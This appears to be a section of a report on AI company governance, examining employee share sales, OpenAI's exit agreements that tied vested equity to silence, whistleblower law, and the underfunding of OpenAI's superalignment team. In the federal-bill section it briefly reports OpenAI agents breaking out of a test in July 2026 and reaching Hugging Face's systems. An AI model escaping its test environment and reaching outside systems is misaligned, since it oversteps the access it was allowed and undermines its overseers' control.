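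Current employees kept their priority when a sale is oversubscribed. In the invented example above, this left the departed officer with $2 million, the same amount the old cap would have allowed her. The new document also did not mention "donation rounds", in which current employees could give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit. The company could exclude former staff from these rounds, which might matter more than the cap to an officer who intends to give away most of her wealth. Because OpenAI made these changes as company policy, former staff still depend on its leaders not to reverse them.

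### The $86 billion sale and the letter to OpenAI's board

A sale can also affect how staff respond when someone tries to hold their chief executive to account. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The company was in the last stages of a sale of employees' shares, led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. That night the sale appeared safe again, because staff were working to bring back Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who had resigned within hours of the dismissal.

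The board instead named another interim chief executive on Sunday night. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, and Altman returned within days. The sale went ahead and ran until March 2024, and OpenAI later invited former employees to take part, The Information reported.

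Staff who hoped to sell therefore had a strong financial reason to sign. Their shares might have sold for far less, or not at all, if Altman had stayed away and his colleagues had followed him. But the public evidence is mostly about timing and incentives, and nobody has shown how many people signed because of the sale.

The signatories had other reasons too. In their letter, they accused the directors of mishandling the dismissal, undermining the company's mission and being unfit to oversee it. The board had told staff very little about why it dismissed Altman, and many of them admired him or feared that years of work would collapse. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone, which made the threat to leave less risky. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a podcast interview the following year that staff had heard the company would be destroyed unless he returned,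 and that some were afraid of retaliation if they opposed him. Toner was defending her own decision, but the fear she described is plausible, because once most of the company had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out to a chief executive who might soon be back.

Recent recruits provide a rough test of the financial explanation. OpenAI still had a 12-month vesting cliff, so people who had joined in the past year had no vested equity to sell. The company had hired heavily that year, after the success of ChatGPT, and over nine in ten employees signed, so many of these recruits must have signed. The prospect of immediate cash cannot explain their signatures, although they too would have lost money if the company's value had collapsed. Matching each signatory to the equity they could have sold would provide a better test, but probably only OpenAI could do this.

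OpenAI's directors had the formal power to remove the chief executive, and they used it when much of the workforce stood to lose a large sum unless the board reversed the decision. Any board that tried to stop a launch on safety grounds could face the same difficulty. However, the OpenAI dispute was not about one dangerous release, so we cannot infer from it how staff would react in that case.

### Share sales from 2024 to 2026

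Tender offers have since grown much larger. In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees with its own money, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. In earlier sales it had brought in investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank to buy the shares. When the company is the buyer, a former employee depends on it for both payment and permission to sell. However, OpenAI used the valuation from its latest funding round, so it does not seem to have taken advantage of its position to lower the price.

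Anthropic planned a similar sale alongside a funding round early in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). This time, buyers seem to have wanted more shares than staff would sell. The final amount was below the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly hoped to buy, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), which cited The Information. Some employees may have held on to their shares because they expected a better price after a stock market listing.

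| Sale | Company valuation | Amount | Buyer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | $157 billion | About $1.5 billion | SoftBank | Goldman, Mint |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Outside investors | Mint |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | At least $350 billion (planned) | Less than $5–6 billion | Outside investors | Bloomberg Law, 金融界 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | OpenAI | Mint |

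These sales can make safety staff more independent. An officer who sells $3 million of shares has less to lose from a delay and can afford to resign. The Anthropic employees who chose not to sell kept their full exposure to the share price, and they gained because the company listed at a far higher valuation. A tender offer lets staff escape the conflict of interest, but those most optimistic about the company are the least likely to sell.

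### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic has now left this system through an initial public offering, which closed on 20 November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares, including those sold under the underwriters' option (Anthropic, 2026). Very little of the money went to existing shareholders, who supplied fewer than 24 million of the first 980 million shares, or about 2.4%, according to the company's pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026).

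OpenAI confidentially filed its paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Wheatley's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, 2026). The company said then that it had not set a date, partly because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027, if not sooner (PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). Until OpenAI lists, its current and former staff depend mainly on sales that the company runs.

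After a listing, shareholders usually have to wait for the end of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period, which keeps heavy selling from pushing down the price. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the schedule in the prospectus, which allows current and former employees, together with officers and directors other than the founders, to sell a combined total of up to 316 million shares on the first day. Further releases follow on set days and after quarterly results. Former employees know the dates in advance and wait no longer than the people who stayed. Once her shares are free of the lock-up, a former safety officer can sell through any broker, and the company can no longer make her wait if it dislikes what she has said.

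The founders must wait longer, and generally cannot sell until Anthropic reports its third-quarter 2027 results or 365 days have passed since the prospectus, whichever comes first. They may, however, transfer up to 29% of their holdings starting in the spring or early summer. Those who decide on releases will therefore keep most of their exposure to the share price through many of the company's next safety decisions.

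A listed company's share price also responds to news every day. Investors in a private company may not set a new price for months, and by then the price reflects a safety problem together with everything else that has happened. After a listing, an officer whose recommendation delays a model and her colleagues may see the share price react within minutes, and they could easily misread the reaction. On Anthropic's second day of trading, its shares fell by as much as 10% before the market opened. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* attributed the drop to fears of insider selling and to weak technology shares elsewhere. If the company had announced a delay that morning, some people would probably have blamed the safety team for the whole fall.

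Public investors also have a legal right to accurate information about risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. A general warning like this may not be enough if the company already knows of a specific problem, because US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as merely possible when it has already happened. An officer's written report of a serious fault therefore becomes harder for executives to ignore, and federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. But executives may then discourage staff from writing such concerns down.

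The officer's own knowledge limits when she can sell. US law forbids trading on important information that the public does not have, and this may well include test results that could delay a major release. In that case, she cannot sell until the company discloses the results, or tip off a friend who might trade on them. Many listed companies deal with this by barring staff from trading during certain periods. Anthropic will instead require most employees to arrange their sales in advance, once they have used their first opportunities to sell. A wealth manager who advises some of them, cited in Mint, thinks this could let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more freely. That would help safety work, since a company worried about insider trading might otherwise share bad test results with only a handful of people.

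A sale fixed in advance can still affect her judgement. Suppose that in December she arranges to sell 10,000 shares on 1 March, provided the price is at least $95. In late February the shares trade at $97, and she sees the four bad test runs. If she recommends a delay at once and the price falls by 5%, to about $92, she will lose the sale and the $970,000 she expected from it. If she spends another week checking the results, the sale will go through. She may have good scientific reasons to check them, but neither she nor anyone else could easily tell whether the money had made those reasons seem stronger.

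## Exit agreements that tied vested equity to silence

Control over share sales gives a company some hold over a safety officer after she resigns. Until May 2024, OpenAI had a much stronger hold, because it warned departing employees in their exit papers that they could lose vested equity unless they signed a contract never to criticise the company.

### How the exit papers worked

According to a commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one line in the employment contract required departing employees to sign a general release or give up even their vested profit participation units. A general release is a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, such as unpaid wages or discrimination. Companies often ask for one in return for severance pay, so a recruit who noticed the line had little reason to expect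 the lifelong ban on criticism that followed.

When an employee left, OpenAI sent her a letter giving her 60 days to sign the release if she wanted to keep her vested units. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), an article for the news site Vox, reported that besides a promise not to sue, the release included a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all her vested equity.

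In practice, some people had far less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven. One employee asked for another week to study them, and a company representative said OpenAI needed a signature within the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing could affect his equity. California requires employers to give departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement, so OpenAI allowed roughly the legal minimum for a decision that could involve millions of dollars.

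The ban on mentioning the agreement made the silence harder to interpret. OpenAI's former staff could not even say "I signed something and can't comment," which would have warned listeners not to read anything into their silence. Outsiders who heard nothing from a departed safety researcher might reasonably have assumed that she had no serious concerns, and colleagues who were thinking of resigning could not learn from her what the company would ask of them.

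### Equity that employees had already earned

Under ordinary vesting terms, an employee who leaves loses her unvested equity but keeps what has vested. The safety officer in the earlier worked example has a $6 million stake, of which $2.5 million has not vested. If she resigned under ordinary terms, she would lose the $2.5 million and keep the other $3.5 million, whatever she said afterwards. Under OpenAI's old terms, she could have lost the whole $6 million if she resigned and refused to sign the exit agreement.

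If she signed, she would keep the $3.5 million but put it at risk whenever she spoke about the company. If she thought a critical interview carried a 10% chance of cancellation, its expected cost would be $350,000, more than three times the $105,000 she would risk if the company could only leave her out of its next share sale. The threat would also have grown with OpenAI's success. If her units rose in value to $20 million, the same interview would have an expected cost of $2 million. Waiting would not have helped, because the promise had no end date.

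OpenAI might well have lost if it had tried to enforce these terms. The forum commenter argued from general principles of contract law that the agreement was unenforceable, because new terms normally require each side to give something new. An employee who promises silence in return for units she already owns receives nothing new, and she could hardly expect a ban on criticism from a line about a general release. But the commenter had not seen the contracts or researched California law, and OpenAI could have replied that the units had depended on a release from the start. An employee would have had seven days to decide whether to risk much of her savings on the terms being unenforceable.

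### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) put his vested equity at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with roughly $350,000.

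In return, Kokotajlo kept the right to give his opinion of OpenAI, though he was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined. A confidentiality clause covers information, such as the results of an unpublished test. A nondisparagement clause also covers opinions, so it would stop a former employee from calling the company reckless even if she revealed no secrets.

His refusal also helped expose the arrangement. People who had signed could not safely confirm that the agreement existed, but he could say publicly that he had given up his equity to avoid signing. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told staff that the provision dated from 2019, so it had stayed out of public view for about five years. Most of the former employees Vox described had given in to the pressure to sign.

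In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, not to retaliate against critics through their vested equity, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. As Sayidali and her co-authors explain, the signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law was of little use to them, because it mostly protects reports of lawbreaking and many of the dangers they feared were not illegal.

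### Altman's account and the signed documents

Piper's article appeared on 17 May 2024, three days after the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned and people began to ask why former staff said so little. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign the exit agreement. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

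The next day Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity. He repeated that OpenAI had never used it, apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have, according to Gizmodo.

Vox published some of the documents four days later. They included incorporation papers for the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed these papers on 10 April 2023. Several passages gave the company almost unlimited power to take back vested equity. Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed a nondisparagement agreement. Kwon told employees that his team had noticed the problem about a month before the article.

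Altman's signature shows that he approved the incorporation papers, but executives do sign long legal documents without reading every clause. The condition in the separation letter would have been harder to overlook, unless executives were signing standard forms that they no longer read. The secrecy clause may also have helped keep senior managers from learning of the practice, since the people with most reason to complain had promised not to mention it.

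Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, did not believe Altman. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal court for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Markov supported it with a sworn declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements and how involved he was in them. Markov had worked at OpenAI during the dispute and could be prosecuted for knowingly making a false statement, but by then he worked for Anthropic, a direct competitor. The jury's verdict in Altman's favour did not settle whether he had lied to employees, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and never reached the merits of his claims, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026).

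### The reversal and its exception

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told its former employees in writing that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, NBC Los Angeles reported. It also promised not to enforce the nondisparagement terms and said it would remove them from its standard exit papers. A spokesperson added that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

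When OpenAI released former employees from their nondisparagement promises, it made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority of past employees". OpenAI did not publish the number or names of the others. A former employee might have wanted to keep a mutual agreement because it may have protected her reputation, but OpenAI could have released her from her promise and still kept its own. People who negotiate mutual terms are likely to be senior, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew most about how the company made its decisions.

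### Why an unused threat can still silence

OpenAI has consistently said that it never took away anyone's vested equity, and no former employee has publicly shown otherwise. This matters to the people who might have lost their savings, but it does not show that the threat had no effect. If 200 people left a company, and all of them signed the agreement and kept quiet for fear of losing their equity, the company would have no reason to cancel anything, and its records would look the same as if all 200 had been happy with the terms.

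We know the threat influenced some people. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left OpenAI about a year earlier, wrote after the reversal that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. Company representatives also reminded hesitant employees of what they could lose, which suggests that OpenAI expected the threat to work.

The number of warnings that the public missed is much harder to estimate. Some former employees had nothing critical to say, and others would have stayed quiet anyway because of confidentiality duties or to protect friendships. The open letter appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff, which fits the idea that the agreements had been holding people back. But the resignations and press coverage were also encouraging people to speak at the time, so we cannot tell from the letter how much the release contributed.

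### Anthropic's nondisparagement agreements

The dispute soon spread to Anthropic. At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked departing staff to sign nondisparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, then Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on the forum a few days later. He said Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He acknowledged that this conflicted with the company's mission and said the company had begun removing the terms on 1 June.

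McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had worked there, disputed that description. He wrote that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms, although Anthropic had since released him from it.

Anthropic's practice was less coercive than OpenAI's. An employee who turns down a severance agreement gives up money she has not yet received, perhaps several months' pay, but keeps all her vested shares. However, companies tend to offer severance to people they are pushing out, who may have the most to criticise. If one of them accepts $200,000 and cannot disclose the terms, the public knows as little about why she is silent as it did about why OpenAI's former staff were.

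The two companies' releases also differed in scope. OpenAI gave up its right to enforce any of its one-sided nondisparagement clauses, whatever the criticism was about. McCandlish promised not to enforce Anthropic's old clauses against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. In October 2024 Anthropic added a standing commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it can amend. Under this commitment, the company will not impose nondisparagement duties that could discourage candidates, employees or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, and any clause it does use must leave them free to disclose that the clause exists. This protects an officer who says that the company released a model too early. It is less clear whether the commitment protects her if she says that the chief executive misled staff about pay, even though his honesty may affect how far people should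 trust his statements on safety.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful reports.

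Their complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. The rule expressly forbids threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because it had made departing employees waive their whistleblower rewards. The SEC also does not need to find that a threat silenced anyone. KBR, an engineering contractor, paid $130,000 in 2015 over a confidentiality statement used in internal investigations, although the SEC knew of no employee it had stopped from reporting. OpenAI's defence that it never cancelled any equity would therefore not have fully answered the complaint.

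Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 asking for evidence that OpenAI had changed its agreements. Altman said publicly that in May the company had voided the nondisparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity. As far as is publicly known, the SEC has taken no action against OpenAI over the agreements. Even a successful complaint would have protected only reports to the SEC about securities law. The rule would not cover the officer with the four bad test runs unless, for example, she believed the company had misled investors about the results.

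### Whistleblower protection in California

California's general law has similar limits. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers for alleged leaks to an outside group. Bullock said the state protects whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably should not protect such disclosures, though he did not conclude that OpenAI had been right to dismiss the three.

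His view is practical, because an outside group may have weak security and no legal duty to protect what it receives, though it may understand a test result better than a prosecutor would. AI companies sometimes invite outside evaluators in. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, said he had been OpenAI's technical contact for an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. Under present law, the company decides which outsiders may see its evidence. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman at the end of October asking him to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but their letter created no legal right.

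California also has a law specifically for advanced AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using any rule or contract to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

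SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that includes many safety officers. It may not cover a researcher like Jacob Coxon, whose job at Anthropic was to train models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed whom the law covers and weakened its safeguards.

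The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The officer with the four bad test runs could hardly say with confidence that the danger was that great. She may find it easier to report that the company broke its own rules, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework promised further tests after such a result and her superiors skipped them, she could report the breach without showing that a catastrophe was likely.

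### The federal bill and EU law

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower threshold, protecting people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

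The AI Whistleblower Protection Act responds directly to the kind of contract that OpenAI used. Chuck Grassley's office argued in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging employees from reporting to the government. The bill would cover former employees and independent contractors and give them six years to bring a claim, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration, where the public would not hear of them.

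The bill is not yet law. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. It was still pending in early November. At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither measure passes before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

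The European Union gives stronger protection in one respect. Its Whistleblower Directive has expressly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The protection extends to former staff and contractors, and employers cannot remove it by contract. A whistleblower may also go to the press in some circumstances, for instance if the authorities fail to act on her report in time or she reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger. However, she must be reporting a breach of EU law, and someone employed in San Francisco may struggle to use the directive against her employer there.

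| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC |
| California's general law | Employees | Suspected lawbreaking | Government, law enforcement or the employer |
| SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities or the employer |
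| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, security flaws and breaches of federal law | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers and contractors | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, the authorities and sometimes the public |

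### Losses that the law does not cover

Even a good whistleblower law depends on proof of retaliation, and a company can usually give another reason for dismissing someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that coworkers deciding whether to speak will notice this.

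An officer can also lose money when nobody retaliates. Suppose she reports a dangerous fault to the attorney general, the law works as intended and she keeps her job. The investigation then becomes public and the share price falls by 20%, so her $3.5 million of vested shares lose $700,000 in value. She cannot recover this loss under a law against retaliation, because investors caused it by reacting to true information, and every other shareholder suffered the same percentage loss.

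A reward could offset some of the damage. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. On a $5 million penalty, the officer would receive between $500,000 and $1.5 million. The federal AI bill offers no rewards, according to The Legal 500. If it did, and the reward depended on the size of the penalty, a whistleblower might earn more by waiting until the company had committed a serious offence than by warning it early.

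## Reporting to the chief executive: the case of OpenAI's superalignment team

A safety officer's superior settles most disagreements about a model inside the company, without involving a regulator or the press. The superior can often do this without rejecting any of the officer's recommendations.

### What a superior controls

The officer with the four bad test runs needs more evidence. With four failures in 200 runs, she can conclude only that the true failure rate is probably between 0.5% and 5%. If she ran the test 2,000 times and saw 40 failures, the likely range would shrink to between about 1.4% and 2.7%. She could also repeat the test in a rebuilt environment to find out whether the old one had caused the problem. Both steps require computing power, or compute, on the same kind of specialised chips that the company uses to train new models and serve customers. Her superior can promise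 in good faith to take her findings seriously and still give her no extra chips until the next quarter. The model is then released on schedule without anyone having overruled her or answered her question.

A superior also decides who becomes safety officer, how many people work under her and whether she is promoted. He can leave her out of the meeting where someone mentions an odd test result, or tell her about a new release date only after customers have heard it. Dismissing her is the most drastic option and the easiest for outsiders to notice. The smaller decisions look like ordinary management, and often are, so an officer who loses two of her six staff may never learn whether her last report had anything to do with it.

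Many companies also decide what their researchers may publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 after running into such limits. Fortune (2024) pointed out that he was not the first person there to have trouble over research. Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that implicitly found fault with the company. An employee could reasonably expect less tolerance than Toner, who was then one of the directors overseeing Altman.

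### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, which would try to work out within four years how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran alignment research there. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed 20% of the compute the company had secured so far. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that most of the old alignment team joined the new one, and quoted Leike as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

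Few safety teams have started from a stronger position than the superalignment team. Sutskever, one of its leaders, sat on OpenAI's board and could vote on whether the chief executive kept his job. The company had also made its promise publicly, so breaking it would be embarrassing.

OpenAI promised to dedicate the compute "over the next four years" but gave no schedule. One person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team never learned whether this meant 20% in each year or 5% a year for four years. It could also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth.

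It was also unclear who would receive the compute. In the announcement, OpenAI promised it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said that many teams would contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge. The 20% also referred only to compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total later grew fivefold, the same amount would be 4% of its compute.

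### The refused requests

According to six people familiar with the superalignment team's work, OpenAI never gave the team anything close to the promised 20% of compute. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers with a new idea between budget meetings could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for it. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

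In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise machines smarter than themselves. But one source said the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious projects.

According to Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker later found that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. If that figure and the pledge refer to the same total, the team received between a fifth and two-fifths of what an even yearly split would have given it. However, the team would also have received 1% to 2% in the early years of the slowest schedule, so OpenAI could have argued that it had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team, about ten months after the launch.

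All of Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both, so we can't check who they were or what grudges they might have held. But the vagueness of the pledge did not help the team, because the people who decided what it meant would otherwise have had to give up the chips.

### The departures of 2024

William Saunders, a researcher on the superalignment team, resigned in February 2024. In April OpenAI dismissed another member, Leopold Aschenbrenner, along with Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who had also worked on safety. The Information reported that the company accused both men of leaking information.

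Aschenbrenner gave his side that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said the supposed leak was a document of safety ideas he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after taking out anything sensitive. Earlier, he had sent members of the board a memo saying that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and the company had given him a formal warning for it. He also said a company lawyer had asked him whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI and what he had done during the attempt to remove Altman. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him for raising security concerns. Outsiders haven't seen the document, so they can't tell whether the company was enforcing a reasonable rule or getting rid of a critic.

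Sutskever announced his resignation on 14 May, and Leike followed within hours. On 17 May Leike explained his reasons in a series of posts and ended by urging his former colleagues to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" (Goldman, 2024). The same day, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

| Who left | When in 2024 | How | What they said publicly |
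|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February | Resigned | He had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April | Dismissed | The alleged leak was harmless, and his memo on security was a major reason for his dismissal |
| Pavel Izmailov | April | Dismissed | No widely reported statement |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Resigned | He had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" |
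| Ilya Sutskever | May | Resigned | He was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI |
| Jan Leike | May | Resigned | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his team had struggled for compute |
| John Schulman | August | Resigned | He wanted to concentrate on alignment research, and OpenAI's leaders had supported that work |
| Miles Brundage | October | Resigned | He wanted to publish more freely, and no AI company was ready for AGI |

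OpenAI also lost Kokotajlo, Schulman and Brundage, who worked outside the superalignment team. In Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described those who left as "individually giving up", with no plan to leave together. This was one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whose work he counted as AGI safety.

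### Why they left

Leike gave the clearest support for the view that commercial pressure drove safety researchers out. He led the team, so he knew what it had asked for and what it received. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o, a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, the day before he resigned. The chips were also commercially useful, since demand for ChatGPT was so high in November 2023 that the company stopped accepting new paying subscribers for about a month.

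That shortage also weakens the argument, because other research teams were probably short of compute too. To show that OpenAI had treated safety research worse, we would need to know how often it turned down similar requests from people working on new products, and it hasn't published those figures. If it refused 80% of requests for extra compute from every team, it would not have singled out the superalignment team, though it would still have failed to give that team the special treatment it had promised.

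OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike but did not address his complaint about compute. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as its models became more consequential. They described an approach that relied heavily on testing models under development, with "a very tight feedback loop" between safety work and the building of new systems. Kahn took this to mean less emphasis on theoretical ways of making far more powerful models safe.

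So the dispute may have been partly about research. Someone who thinks people learn to make AI safe mainly by building and testing it will see little point in spending a fifth of the company's compute on systems that don't exist yet. According to Tech Brew, Altman later told the New Yorker that much of traditional AI safety did not fit his "vibes". When OpenAI moved the team's members into its main research division, it argued that they would do more good there than working separately. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously, although he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

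However, Leike thought OpenAI was neglecting security, monitoring and resistance to attack, among other subjects, and all three matter for models already in use. His team had also tested its ideas on real models. Even if the disagreement about research was honest, one side controlled the other's budget and had a financial reason to prefer safety work that improves the next product.

The failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 is another possible explanation for Sutskever's resignation. Sutskever had voted for the removal and had given Altman the news himself. He later said he "deeply regretted" his part in it, and he lost his seat on the board. Kahn's sources said he never returned to work and had no further role in directing the team. These events are enough to explain his resignation six months later, though he seems to have distrusted Altman for some time. According to Semafor's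 *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), he was one of the people at OpenAI who had compiled memos accusing Altman of deception.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team had more trouble getting compute after November because, with Sutskever absent, nobody on it had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source disagreed, saying that the trouble had begun at the start. Both accounts may be right if the company was already refusing requests in the autumn and then refused more. But if the shortage began before the attempt to remove Altman, revenge for that attempt cannot fully explain it.

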